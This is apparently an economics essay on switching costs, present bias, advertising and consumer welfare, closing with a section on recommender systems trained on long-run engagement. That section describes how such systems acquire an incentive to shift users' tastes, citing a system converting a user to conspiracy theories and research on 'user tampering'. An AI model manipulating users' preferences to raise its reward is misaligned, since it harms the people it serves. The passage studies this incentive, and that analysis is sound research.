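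Suppose she needs electricity for 24 months and pays p more per month than she would with another supplier. She can switch at the start of any month, with an effort that feels as costly as losing 50. If she waits one month, she overpays once more and then makes the same effort, which today seems to cost only β(p + 50). She therefore waits as long as

β(p + 50) ≤ 50.

If β is 0.8, she waits whenever p is 12.5 or less. Next month she makes the same comparison and waits again, so her supplier can overcharge her by 12.5 a month for two years, or 300 in total. A customer with β = 1 would switch immediately if she expected to lose more than 50 in total.

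More chances to switch can make her worse off. If she could switch every week, she would put up with an overcharge of 12.5 a week, or about 1,300 over the two years, unless a price cap prevented it. If she could switch only every six months, waiting would be expensive, and her supplier could overcharge her by no more than 62.5 in total. Heidhues and colleagues call this the "competition paradox", because more firms and marketing bring more frequent offers, which can raise prices.

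The customer also has little reason to compare first offers, since she expects to leave for a better one anyway, so a firm that cuts its first price slightly may attract nobody. But when firms' products are identical, the model also has an equilibrium in which all first prices equal cost. In that equilibrium, the customer does not plan to switch, so she compares first offers, and competition keeps prices low.

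Sign-up bonuses may not help customers. In an example by Heidhues and colleagues, a service lasts for 100 periods, switching takes effort worth 100, and the present-bias parameter β is 0.5. One firm offers a bonus of 150 and charges 20 per period, while the other offers 180 and charges 1. The customer plans to collect both bonuses and end with the lower price, so she signs up with the expensive firm first. But she keeps putting off the switch and pays 2,000 in return for a bonus of 150. If she had started with the other firm and stayed there, she would have come out 80 ahead.

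Neither firm would make these offers in equilibrium. If 20 is the highest price allowed, both charge 20 and pay a bonus of 100, which returns only 5 percent of the customer's payments to her. Heidhues and colleagues built the model so that competition would fail completely, and they acknowledge that under other assumptions competition could just be weak. For example, a customer who prefers to receive money sooner has some reason to take the larger bonus first.

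When firms can choose how much to spend on marketing, they spend much of their profit trying to reach the customer before their rivals. Heidhues and colleagues note that American credit card issuers sent 341 million mail offers a month in 2017 and 2018. Heavy marketing and high prices are also consistent with other explanations, but these generally need separate assumptions for the marketing and the prices.

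There is better evidence that the effort of switching alone cannot explain why people stay. Heidhues and colleagues cite Benjamin Handel's estimate that failing to change health insurance plans cost employees $2,032 on average, which seems far more than the trouble of changing would justify. Whether people misjudge their own future behaviour is less certain. In a study of payday loans that Heidhues and colleagues also cite, only the least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again. The phone users in Allcott and colleagues' experiment also predicted their own behaviour well. Other mistakes, such as underestimating the effort of switching or being too confident of remembering to do it, would lead to similar prices.

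The cause of the delay matters to a regulator who wants to help customers switch suppliers. A website that compares offers makes switching easier, which lowers the price a supplier can charge. But if the website also lets people switch on any day, customers who procrastinate may find it easier to put off the decision, and their suppliers may be able to charge them more.

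## Switching costs in real markets: groceries, toll-free numbers and supermarkets

Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices in most markets, but in theory they can also lower them. Economists have tested this by estimating how loyal shoppers are and calculating the prices that would result, and by observing what happened to prices when a change in regulation suddenly made switching easier. In separate studies, economists have examined whether firms invest less in customers when they need money now.

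### How loyal are buyers of orange juice?

*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2006) uses the grocery purchases of households in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995. About 350 of these households bought refrigerated orange juice regularly enough to study, and over 400 bought margarine in tubs. Parkay accounted for only 9 percent of the margarine purchases, yet households whose last purchase was Parkay chose it again 83 percent of the time. Loyalty could explain these figures, but so could a small group of people who had always liked Parkay best.

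Temporary sales help to distinguish lasting taste from state dependence. Suppose a household that usually buys Tropicana switches to Minute Maid during a sale. If only lasting taste matters, the household should return to Tropicana as soon as the sale ends. If it keeps buying Minute Maid at the ordinary price, that suggests state dependence. Supermarkets change their prices often enough to produce many such switches.

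The estimate still depends on how well the model describes differences in taste. Earlier researchers usually assumed that tastes follow a bell curve. But some households in the data liked Shedd's margarine much more than others, so the distribution had two peaks. Fitting a single bell curve made the average household look more loyal than it was. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi combined several bell curves, and the model still fitted better when it included state dependence. In later work on inertia, Dubé and colleagues also ruled out temporary changes in taste as the cause.

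Loyalty can be expressed in money as the price difference that would just cancel it. On average, this difference was 13 percent of the price for margarine and 19 percent for orange juice. A household that liked two brands of juice equally would stay with the one it bought last unless the other was about a fifth cheaper. For the most loyal 5 percent of households, the difference was 60 percent or more.

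These figures may be too low. Shoppers have usually bought margarine for years before a researcher's records begin, and those earlier purchases depend on their tastes. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, tested the usual shortcuts on simulated shoppers whose true average loyalty was 1. With 30 shopping trips per shopper, assuming no loyalty at the start gave an estimate of 0.76, and treating starting loyalty as unrelated to taste gave 3.04. Their own method, which calculates how likely each shopper was to begin with each brand, gave 1.07. They applied it to real margarine purchases and concluded that the 2010 study of inertia had underestimated loyalty by more than half.

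All of these models also assume that only the last brand bought matters. The slow preferences of interstate movers would count as lasting taste.

### From loyalty to prices

Dubé and colleagues had to calculate what these brands would cost if shoppers had no loyalty, because nobody had observed those prices. They began with a simple market in which two identical firms compete for one customer, who may also buy nothing. Her liking for each brand varies at random from week to week, and she gets an extra benefit s from the brand she bought last. Each unit costs 0.5 to make, and the firms are patient, with a discount factor γ of 0.998 per period.

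| Switching cost s | Current supplier's price | Rival's price | Average price paid | Chance that she does not switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 76% |
| 1 | 1.87 | 1.24 | 1.61 | 73% |
| 2 | 1.89 | 0.56 | 1.44 | 72% |
| 3 | 1.93 | 0 | 1.44 | 77% |
| 4 | 2.15 | 0 | 1.86 | 87% |
| 5 | 2.34 | 0 | 2.18 | 94% |

As the switching cost s grows, a customer's current supplier charges her a little more and the rival charges her much less. She switches often enough to benefit from the rival's offers, so the average price falls at first. It does not exceed its original level until s is about twice the original price.

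The average begins to rise at about the point where the rival's price reaches zero, the lowest price the model allows. When Dubé and colleagues make the two products more alike, the same happens at a smaller switching cost. Part of the increase may therefore come from the price floor. If the rival could pay a customer to switch, the average might stay down until switching costs were higher.

Product differences matter here because they give firms a margin that competition can reduce. If the products are identical and there is no switching cost, competition already drives the price down to cost. Dubé and colleagues show that adding a switching cost s in this case lets the current supplier charge up to (1 − γ)s above cost without losing the customer. With a unit cost of 20, s = 10 and γ = 0.9, the customer pays 21 while the rival offers 11. She never accepts the offer because it only just makes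 up for the cost of leaving, so she pays more than the 20 she would pay without lock-in.

Dubé and colleagues then solved the differentiated market again for firms that ignore the future, setting γ to zero and keeping the customer, her loyalty and the costs the same. The average price rose steadily with s. Such a firm can still charge a loyal customer more, but it has no reason to take a loss to win her. The difference between the two results therefore measures the effect of investing. This effect includes the current supplier's response, since a supplier that expects its rival to try to win the customer also keeps its own price down.

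The result that higher switching costs always raise prices when firms ignore the future is less general. In a second version of the model, the customer loses s when she switches instead of gaining it when she stays. Higher switching costs then make the option of buying nothing more attractive, and the average price can fall even if firms ignore the future. Comparing these firms with patient ones is still the right way to measure investment, but a fall in price does not prove that firms are investing.

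Dubé and colleagues simplified the orange juice market to two brands and five types of customer, and the margarine market to four brands and two types. Each firm now charged everyone the same price. At the estimated level of loyalty, Minute Maid cost 1.49 instead of 1.51, and the most popular margarine cost 1.39 instead of 1.42. In the second version of the model, prices were 1 to 7 percent lower than without switching costs. The 2009 version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* reports simulated prices up to 18 percent lower, with no increase even when switching costs are about as large as the price of the product.

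When Dubé and colleagues tripled the estimated loyalty in their 2006 draft, Tropicana cost more than it would have with no loyalty, but margarine prices were still falling. Roughly doubling the loyalty estimate for margarine, as Simonov and colleagues suggest, would therefore probably not overturn the margarine result. Orange juice would come closer to the turning point.

In the first version, Tropicana's profit rose by more than half even though its price fell, because loyalty made customers value the juice more and buy more of it. In the second version, every firm earned less. The first version fitted the margarine purchases better, but the choice between versions matters more for profits than for prices.

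The calculation leaves out the supermarket, which sells all the brands and sets the price on the shelf. It also assumes that firms play a particular kind of equilibrium, which Dubé and colleagues could find only by computer and could not prove exists in general. They estimated loyalty from what people bought, then used the model to calculate its effect on prices.

### When businesses could keep their phone numbers

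An American regulation provided a more direct test. Until May 1, 1993, a business that changed the telephone carrier for its toll-free calls had to give up its number, because the three digits after 800 identified the carrier. Mail-order firms had printed these numbers in catalogues and advertisements, so changing them was expensive. A new routing system then made the numbers portable.

Viard, in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied how this affected prices. His main data were 219 contracts that AT&T filed between 1990 and 1994 for private networks serving large businesses. Only some of the contracts included toll-free calls. Customers had always been able to keep their other numbers, so the contracts without toll-free calls show how prices were changing for other reasons. Regulators published the fees that AT&T paid to local telephone companies, so Viard could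 account for the cost of each kind of call.

The market was also close to what the theory describes, because the law required AT&T to offer the same terms to new and existing customers in similar circumstances. AT&T might have evaded this rule by writing new contracts for new customers and revising old ones for existing customers, but Viard found no significant difference between the two kinds of contract.

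Before portability, contracts with toll-free calls cost about 5 percent more than those without, after adjustment for costs and other differences. Their prices then fell by 7.8 percent (standard error 2.3 points), while prices in the comparison group did not change significantly. Some of the fall came after the authorities had decided on portability but before it took effect, as one would expect if customers and firms looked ahead.

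Toll-free calls made up less than a third of the average contract. Viard estimates that the price of the calls themselves fell by about 14 percent, similar to the drop he found for toll-free services that AT&T and MCI sold separately. Prices also fell more on larger contracts, whose customers probably had more to lose from changing a well-known number.

The result is more striking because toll-free traffic increased almost ninefold between 1985 and 1999. Firms have more reason to invest in customers when a market is growing, so easier switching could have raised prices. Prices fell because the firms' power over existing customers had mattered more.

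Viard considered two other explanations, but there is evidence against both. The first is that AT&T may have owned the best combinations of digits, such as those that spelled a word, and lost this advantage when numbers became portable. MCI also cut its prices, though, and only 5 percent of the numbers in a sample of mail-order firms used the relevant digits to spell anything. The second is that price regulation of AT&T's separate toll-free services ended on the same date. AT&T had been charging well below the legal limit, and a firm constrained by the limit would have raised its prices once it was gone.

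Other studies of services also suggest that switching costs raise prices, though most of this evidence is weaker. Dubé and colleagues cite one study in which mobile number portability also lowered prices, and another in which higher switching costs for credit cards were associated with higher prices. Viard cites Sharpe's finding that banks paid higher interest on deposits in places where more people moved in and out. None of these settings had a comparison group as clear as the contracts without toll-free calls.

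### Which markets become more expensive

Switching costs are smaller for orange juice than for toll-free calls, which could reconcile the results. Changing juice brands costs a shopper perhaps a fifth of the price of a carton, and many shoppers do change. A business that gave up its telephone number might lose orders for years. If average prices fall and then rise as switching costs increase, juice may be in the range where they fall and toll-free calls in the range where they rise. Number portability would then lower prices by reducing large switching costs, even though small switching costs also lower prices.

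The sizes of the firms matter as well. Suppose two firms have unit costs of 20, and customers' tastes are spread evenly between them so that each charges 30 when switching costs nothing. Now let s be 5, and let one firm begin with a share σ of 80 percent of the customers. If both firms count only today's profit, each charges

p = 30 + s(2σ − 1)/3.

The large firm charges 31 and makes 55 percent of the sales, while the small one charges 29, so the average price is 30.1. The two price changes almost cancel. If s were half as large, the average would rise by only a quarter as much.

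The small firm charges less because most of the people it could attract are its rival's customers, and it must compensate them for switching. Arie and Grieco call this the compensating effect in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*. It gives firms a reason to cut prices even if they ignore future profit. Much of the earlier theory left this effect out by assuming switching costs so high that none of the customers a small price cut could win were loyal to another firm.

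With one more period and a discount factor of 0.9, each customer a firm wins today adds about 3.3 to its profit next period, which is worth 3 now. Both firms therefore act as if their unit cost were 3 lower, and if customers do not look ahead, the average price falls to about 27. This effect is proportional to s, so when switching costs are small, the effect of investing is much larger than the net effect of harvesting.

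The balance changes if one firm makes nearly all the sales, perhaps because its product is better. The average price is then close to that firm's price, and a low price from its rival helps few buyers. Cabral, in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices*, concludes that switching costs make competitive markets more competitive and uncompetitive markets even less competitive. He calls a market competitive if two firms are nearly evenly matched or if sellers are very patient.

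AT&T's share of the toll-free market was 80 percent in early 1990 and still 67 percent in late 1994. Higher prices under lock-in are therefore consistent with both Cabral's result and very high switching costs, and a single change in one market cannot show which mattered more.

An unequal market may also become more equal over time, as it does in Beggs and Klemperer's model. *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs* finds that higher switching costs slow this process, which keeps prices high for longer, but make competition fiercer once the firms are of similar size. It concludes that regulators should worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets. That advice may be too relaxed if a market takes longer to become more equal than a customer expects to stay in it.

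Customers who look ahead respond less to a price cut, so lock-in is more likely to lower prices when firms care about the future and their customers do not.

He and Siebert (2021) applied a similar approach to beer and again found that prices first fall and then rise as switching costs increase. Low-quality brands had to cut their prices more than high-quality brands, which were partly protected because their buyers were less sensitive to price. The effect on individual firms can therefore differ considerably from the effect on the average price.

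### When a firm needs the money now

If low prices are an investment, a firm that suddenly values later profit less should raise its price. The firm in the last section has a unit cost of 20 and 100 − 2p customers at price p. When each customer's later purchases are worth 7.2 to it today, it charges 31.4. Suppose its bank then refuses to renew a loan, and the firm values those purchases half as much. It should raise its price to 33.2, although neither its costs nor its customers have changed.

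A recession makes this harder to see because both kinds of firm should lower their prices. If the number of customers falls to 90 − 2p, a firm with plenty of cash should charge 28.9, and a firm that is short of money should charge 30.7, or 6 percent more. A good test therefore has to compare firms with different finances during the same recession.

Judith Chevalier and David Scharfstein made this comparison for American supermarkets in *Capital-Market Imperfections and Countercyclical Markups* (1996). Many chains had taken on heavy debt in the 1980s, often through leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company largely with money that the company itself must repay. During the recession of 1990 and 1991, chains with more debt tended to raise their prices relative to chains with less. They also studied oil-dependent states, where the 1986 fall in oil prices caused a local recession. National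 chains, which still had income from elsewhere, lowered their prices relative to chains that depended on the region.

The second comparison is useful because supermarket chains did not cause the oil price to fall. Still, local and national chains may have served different neighbourhoods, and chains that took on a lot of debt may have differed from their rivals in other ways. Some economists argue that margins are high in recessions because firms find it easier to avoid price wars when there is less business to fight over. That could raise prices at every chain, but it would not by itself explain why the chains short of money raised theirs more.

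Exchange rates can change the value of later profit without any change in a firm's finances. Kenneth Froot and Paul Klemperer analysed this in *Exchange Rate Pass-Through When Market Share Matters* (1989). Suppose the firm in the example is German, with costs in marks, and sells in the United States. The dollar rises by 25 percent, so a unit that cost 20 dollars to make now costs 16. If the rise is permanent, the firm should cut its price from 31.4 to 29.4 dollars.

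If the dollar will soon fall back, a dollar of profit earned today buys more marks than one earned next year, so an American customer's later purchases are worth only 5.76 of today's dollars instead of 7.2. The firm therefore cuts its price only to 30.1. Both its cost and the value of later purchases have fallen by 20 percent, so if those purchases had originally been worth more than 20 dollars, the firm would have raised its price despite its lower cost.

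Froot and Klemperer used surveys of exchange-rate forecasts to separate exchange-rate changes that people expected to last from those they expected to be temporary, and found some support for the theory in American import prices of the 1980s. The dollar had only one large rise and fall in that decade, so there are few independent observations. Firms that dislike changing their dollar prices would also respond little to a temporary change in the exchange rate, even if they had no interest in market share.

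In *Inflation Dynamics during the Financial Crisis* (2017), Simon Gilchrist and colleagues matched the prices that American producers report to the government with the same firms' accounts. During the financial crisis in 2008, firms with little cash or other liquid assets raised their prices, while firms with plenty cut theirs. This is what we would expect if the firms short of cash were giving up future customers for money they needed immediately. It could also happen if firms that held little cash before the crisis had different products or costs from the others.

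Ryan Kim found the opposite in *The Effect of the Credit Crunch on Output Price Dynamics* (2021). He used the failure of Lehman Brothers to identify producers whose banks cut back on lending, and followed the retail prices of their goods. Those producers lowered their prices by about 15 percent more than others did. Kim attributes this to their selling off inventories to raise cash.

Whether a firm depends on a troubled bank is probably more a matter of chance than how much cash it holds, which is a reason to take Kim's result seriously. But both findings can be true. A firm with a large stock of goods can get cash quickly by cutting prices, while a firm with little stock and loyal customers can get it by raising them.

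## Whether consumers are better off when their tastes are changed

The investment models show when a firm profits from changing what customers want, but not whether the change benefits them. The rule V = m/(r + δ) gives the same value to a taste that a customer is glad to have acquired and to one she would pay to lose.

Suppose a bag of dark roast coffee costs 6. Before an advertising campaign, a shopper would have paid at most 4 for it, so she didn't buy it. After the campaign she would pay up to 9, and she buys it. Economists usually measure a buyer's benefit by her consumer surplus, which is the most she would pay minus the price. The purchase is a loss of 2 by her old taste and a gain of 3 by her new one. Her decision to buy doesn't help us choose between the two figures, because she made it with the new taste.

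In 1928, Braithwaite judged consumers' welfare by the tastes they had before advertising changed them. Bagwell recounts that she showed a monopolist's advertising can benefit consumers by this standard only if the price falls, because the advertising leads them to buy things they would not otherwise have thought worth the money.

Using the new taste doesn't always favour the advertiser either. Suppose the shopper valued the coffee at 4 and already bought it at a price of 3, and the campaign raises her valuation to 9 and the price to 6. If we apply the new taste to both purchases, her surplus falls from 6 to 3, because she pays more for the same coffee.

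### Too much advertising by either standard

In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1978) gave a general argument that a firm with market power advertises too much. They counted the firm's profit as part of social welfare and judged consumers by one fixed set of tastes. The result held whether they used the tastes from before the advertising or after it.

Bagwell's example of persuasive advertising, in which a campaign multiplies willingness to pay by g, shows how the argument works. With its prices multiplied by 100 and a population of 1,000 people, willingness to pay ranges evenly from 0 to 100 before the campaign. A unit costs 20 to make. If the campaign costs 24,556 × (g − 1)², the firm earns the most profit at g = 1.5, where it spends 6,139 on advertising and raises its price from 60 to 85. The number of buyers rises from 400 to 433.

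If the firm cuts its advertising slightly, to g = 1.48, its best price falls to 84. It loses 491 of profit before advertising costs but saves 481 on advertising, so it is only 10 worse off. The net loss is small because the firm started at its most profitable level of advertising, where a slight change in either direction has little effect on profit. Its customers, however, each pay 1 less, saving them about 432 in total.

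In general, for a small change in advertising,

ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − QΔP,

where W is the combined welfare of the firm and its customers, Π is profit after advertising costs, Q is the quantity sold and P is the price. A price rise moves money from customers to the firm. The firm counts this money as a gain, but for society as a whole it is only a transfer. At the firm's optimum ΔΠ is close to zero, so a small cut in advertising that lowers the price raises W.

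The choice between old and new tastes hardly affects this result. For a small cut in advertising, it matters only for the few people who stop buying, in this case about one person. Customers gain about 432 judged by their tastes just before the cut, and nearly the same judged by their tastes just after it. Judged by their tastes before there was any advertising, they gain 458, because the person who stops buying had been paying 85 for something she would once have valued at 57.

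The choice matters more for the whole campaign, as this table of consumer surplus shows.

| Tastes used to judge | Without the campaign | With the campaign | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tastes in both cases | 8,000 | −2,889 | −10,889 |
| New tastes in both cases | 24,000 | 14,083 | −9,917 |
| Whatever tastes people have at the time | 8,000 | 14,083 | +6,083 |

The campaign raises the firm's profit by 6,028, which is less than customers lose in either of the first two rows. Everyone gains in the third row. Dixit and Norman's method excludes that row because it requires the same standard before and after the change.

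### When advertising does not raise the price

Their result for a monopolist depends on advertising raising the price. If it lowers the price, QΔP is negative and the same formula implies that the firm advertises too little.

In theory, consumers can end up better or worse off. Advertising that only tells people a product exists brings in more customers like the existing ones, and Bagwell shows that a monopolist with constant unit costs then has no reason to change its price. If unit costs instead fall as output rises, the price may fall.

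The evidence on how advertising affects prices is also mixed. In *Advertising's Elusive Economic Rationale*, Driver notes that spectacle prices fell under advertising, although economists still dispute whether they fell after adjusting for quality. He also reports evidence that advertising raises the prices of beer, tobacco and cleaning products. Dixit and Norman's conclusion about monopoly therefore cannot apply to all advertising, and economists have to check the price effect in each market.

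Dixit and Norman found that when several firms compete, advertising can be excessive even if it lowers prices. Part of what each firm gains from advertising is business taken from the others, which is no gain to society.

### What the critics wanted to count

A second objection concerns people who would have bought the product anyway. Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the original article, proposed including the direct effect of advertising on consumer surplus. If a campaign makes a watch more prestigious, someone who would have bought it anyway may get more for her money.

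When the firm cuts g from 1.5 to 1.48, each buyer pays 1 less but values the product about 1.57 less on average. If the lower valuation is a real loss, customers lose 245 in total instead of gaining 432 (third row of the table). Bagwell uses this measure and concludes that the monopolist in the example advertises too little, even though its advertising raises the price.

Both sides agree about every price and purchase, but they disagree about whether the campaign gave people something or only changed how they rate what they already had. If it only changed their ratings, the third row compares values measured on two different scales. Dixit and Norman's reply, *Advertising and Welfare* (1979), was published directly after the comment. They had already acknowledged that their approach ignores any increase in the value of units people were already buying, which follows from holding tastes fixed.

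Carl Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, identified a problem that arises even with fixed tastes. Dixit and Norman assume that, before the advertising, the product already went to the people who value it most by the new tastes. Suppose instead that Ann values a lamp at 12 and buys it for 10, while Ben has no interest in lamps. A campaign makes Ben value the lamp at 30 and raises the price to 11. By the new tastes, Ann's surplus falls from 2 to 1, but Ben's rises from 0 to 19. Dixit and Norman's formula counts each extra unit as worth roughly its price to the buyer, so it misses most of Ben's gain. The problem doesn't arise in the table because the campaign there multiplies everybody's valuation by the same number, so the people who valued the product most still do, but real campaigns often aim at people who, like Ben, had no interest in the product.

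Judged by his old tastes, Ben has lost 11. Shapiro's objection therefore weakens the claim that advertising is excessive by both the old and the new tastes, but it is no reason to prefer the new tastes as the standard.

Sometimes the choice of standard makes no difference. Steedman's *Advertising, Welfare Economics and Ethics* describes a case in which one party uses up some of its own goods to make another want what it sells. Suppose A owns 100 apples and B owns 100 loaves, and without any persuasion they would trade until each had 50 of both. A instead spends 5 apples on promotion, which makes B willing to give more bread for each apple. If A ends up with 52 apples and 54 loaves, B is left with 43 apples and 46 loaves. B has less of both goods than without the promotion, and so is worse off by the old tastes, the new ones or any others that value both goods. Steedman points out that the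 diagram for this case also describes a lender who spends resources on making borrowers more impatient, so that they accept a higher interest rate.

### Stable tastes and different products

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, avoid choosing between old and new tastes by assuming that tastes do not change. In their theory, households use purchases, time and knowledge to produce the things they ultimately want, such as health or prestige. Someone who often listens to good music comes to listen more because practice makes each hour more rewarding. Becker and Murphy later developed this idea into the theory of rational addiction.

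If advertising makes one unit of a product priced at P yield g units of prestige, a unit of prestige costs P/g. In the running example, a unit of prestige costs 60 before the campaign and 85/1.5, or 56.7, afterwards. The product's price rises 42 percent, but the price of prestige falls about 6 percent, so more people buy the product.

Bagwell describes a related welfare test by Nichols, under which customers gain from more of a monopolist's advertising if it raises g by a larger percentage than it raises the price. The campaign in the example passes because it raises g by 50 percent and the price by 42 percent.

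However, Stigler and Becker say that advertising makes the household believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more from the product. So even if tastes are stable, we have to find out whether the advertisement was true before we can judge whether the consumer is better off. The buyer of an advertised watch gets the extra prestige if everyone admires it. But if she only imagines their admiration, she pays 85 for what she could once have had for 60, and the first row of the table is the better measure of what happened to her.

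Stigler and Becker argued that economists should assume tastes are stable if doing so gives more useful explanations of behaviour. They did not claim that anyone could prove this assumption directly. An assumption can predict purchases well without showing that the purchases benefit anyone.

### Advertisements as goods and bads

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, treat advertisements as something people consume. A person has stable preferences over both the advertisement and the product, and seeing the advertisement makes the product worth more to her, much as butter makes bread worth more. She would pay to see an advertisement she likes, but someone has to compensate her for seeing one she dislikes, which television companies can do with free programmes.

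Becker and Murphy conclude that there may be too much advertising or too little, depending on several variables. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, concludes from their theory that most of what we call advertising is a bad. He also points out that an advertisement can increase demand by making people unhappy with what they already own.

Suppose a woman values her old shoes at 40 and a new pair at 50, so she would pay at most 10 to replace them. An advertisement then makes her feel shabby in the old pair, which she now values at 25, while she still values the new pair at 50. She would now pay up to 25, so she buys the new pair for 20 and is left with 50 − 20 = 30. Buying was the right choice once she had seen the advertisement, but she is 10 worse off than if she had never seen it and had kept shoes she valued at 40. An economist who looked only at her purchase would record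 a gain of 5, because 30 is 5 more than the value she now places on the old pair.

If she chose to watch the advertisement to see a programme, and knew how the advertisement would affect her, the programme was presumably worth at least 10 to her. This defence fails if she didn't foresee the effect, or if she couldn't avoid the advertisement, as in Bagwell's example of one on a passing bus. Bagwell compares such advertising to pollution, which markets can oversupply.

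### What evidence could separate the explanations

An advertisement's content is a poor guide to how it works. Stigler and Becker note that an offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents is both purely factual and highly persuasive.

If an advertisement works by telling people about a product, it should have less effect on those who have already tried it. Driver describes a study by Ackerberg of American television advertising in the 1980s for Yoplait 150, a yoghurt. The advertising influenced new customers more than experienced ones, as the informative view predicts. Driver objects that the brand was unusual because its advertising stated the number of calories, so the result may not apply to products with vaguer messages. People who have never tried the yoghurt may also be easier to persuade, which would produce the same pattern.

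In an experiment, researchers could give some customers accurate facts about the product and see whether their preference disappears, which would suggest that it rested on a false belief. They could also compare what people choose in public and in private. A preference based on prestige should weaken when nobody else can see the brand, and it should depend on whether other people have seen the advertising. A preference based on a changed taste for the flavour should remain in both tests.

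It is hard to distinguish a changed taste from a stable taste for the product and its advertisement together, which is the complementary view. Both can produce the same demand curve, and Bagwell notes that the example of persuasive advertising also fits the complementary view. Stigler and Becker predict that competition to supply prestige can strengthen a firm's reason to advertise, but this is difficult to test because prestige is not sold separately.

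Becker and Murphy's approach suggests measuring how much people would pay to see or avoid advertisements, which sales records don't include. Surveys are a poor substitute. Driver cites research in which most people said they enjoyed advertisements, but a very large majority also found them "way too annoying". Even a good measurement would need careful interpretation, because someone who pays to avoid an advertisement may find it boring or may worry that it will persuade her.

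### What later approval can show

Each of the three views requires different evidence to judge whether a change in preferences was good for someone. If accurate information caused the change, a person's later opinion deserves more weight than her earlier one because she knows more. Researchers can test whether information was the cause by giving the same facts to other people without the sales message. If the influence complements the product, the right comparison is between having both and having neither. For the woman buying shoes, this compares her 30 with the new shoes to her 40 before the advertisement. Asking whether she is now glad she bought them instead compares her 30 to the 25 she would have had in the old pair.

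If the influence changed her tastes, asking whether she approves afterwards is the same as applying the new-taste standard. The coffee shopper is glad that the campaign won her over, but she might have been just as glad to drink tea if a tea company had reached her first. Any influence strong enough to create the approval will pass this test. The same problem arises when an AI system shapes preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob values conspiracy theories once the system has converted him, so his satisfaction cannot show that the system should have converted him.

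Consumers' old tastes are not always a better standard than their new ones for judging whether a change made them better off. A teenager who dislikes classical music may consider years of piano lessons a loss, then value them for the rest of his life. Rejecting every change that people would have refused beforehand would rule out much of education.

It helps to ask consumers again whether they approve, after the influence has had time to fade. If a preference has a half-life of 6.6 weeks and nothing renews it, only about an eighth is left after 20 weeks, and approval then depends much less on the original campaign. Waiting is impractical for brand preferences that last for decades, or for habits that people keep renewing by use.

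Regret about a purchase is usually stronger evidence of harm than approval is of benefit, because an influence that makes people like a product also makes them more likely to say they are glad they bought it. If they regret buying it anyway, they do so despite the influence, and by the standard most favourable to the firm.

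## Recommender systems trained on long-run reward

A recommender system is a program that chooses which videos, posts or songs a person sees next. Many show whatever the user is most likely to click now, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend toward using reinforcement learning to increase engagement over longer periods. If what a user watches this week affects what she likes next week, this training can lead the system to invest in her tastes, as a firm does when it advertises.

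Suppose a video service can show a woman a cooking programme, which she would watch for 10 minutes, or a football programme, which she would watch for 6. If the reward is minutes watched, showing football lowers today's reward by 4 minutes. But it also makes her a little more interested in football, and the service has a lot of football to show her, so she watches m extra minutes each later week for as long as the interest lasts. Her interest is the preference stock, the 4 minutes given up are the investment in it, and the later viewing is the return.

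After serving enough users, a system trained on accumulated reward may come to favour football, even without any concept of taste, because showing football early led to more viewing later.

### Three conditions for influence to pay

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse such problems with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects. In their example, one arrow runs from the posts a system recommends to the user's opinion, and another from her opinion to her clicks, which are the reward. They prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control her opinion if and only if it contains a path from the system's decision, through her opinion, to the reward.

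Their definition of this incentive uses a thought experiment. Keep the post on the user's screen the same, but give her the opinion X that some other post d would have produced. Let U be the reward under the best policy and U(X_d) the reward after this change. If

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

for every best policy, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her opinion, because her opinion is a means of getting reward.

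Carey, Langlois and colleagues had already stated the two conditions in words in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020). The selected content must influence the user's opinion, and the changed opinion must influence the system's objective. Earlier definitions required only the second condition, so they included incentives to control things that no decision could affect. For example, the opinion a user had before she joined the service affects her clicks, but no recommendation can change it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the two conditions as ability and motive.

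Both can hold when the influence is not worth its cost. The arrows are the same whether the football programme adds an hour of viewing a week or a hundredth of a second, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of different incentives. The investment rule supplies a third, economic condition, that the discounted return must exceed the reward the system gives up:

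γm/(1 − γρ) > cost.

### How retention and patience change the answer

The table gives the value of a change in preferences that adds one unit of reward a week, starting next week.

| Discount factor γ | Retention of 0.9 a week (half-life 6.6 weeks) | Half-life of 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 a year | 9.9 | 605 |
| 0.99 a week | 9.1 | 93 |
| 0.9 a week | 4.7 | 8.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 20-year half-life is an illustration, not an estimate for AI. It is close to the 26.5-year half-life that Bronnenberg and colleagues found for grocery brands, which people had bought for much of their lives.

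As in the basic calculation, durability matters mainly when the system discounts future reward slowly. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the more durable preference is worth about 61 times as much as the one that fades within weeks, but with a factor of 0.9 a week it is worth less than twice as much.

In the football example, the investment gives up 4 minutes of viewing. Under the more patient training, this is worthwhile if the new interest adds at least 24 seconds of viewing a week when it fades at the faster rate, or at least 0.4 seconds a week when its half-life is 20 years. Under the less patient training, the thresholds are 51 and 27 seconds a week.

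These values assume that the woman keeps using the service. If she has a 1 percent chance of leaving for good each week, the 605 falls to 85, while the 9.9 falls only to 9.0. Models of switching costs include the same correction for the chance of losing a customer. Football she watches on a rival service also adds nothing to these values, so a long-lasting taste can be worth much less to the company that created it than its half-life suggests.

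Training may also stop counting reward after a fixed number of steps. With no discounting and a limit of ten weeks, the two preferences are worth 6.5 and 10. With a limit of a year, they are worth 10 and 51. A company that plans decades ahead may still train its recommender on runs too short to make lasting changes in taste worthwhile.

### What happened to simulated users

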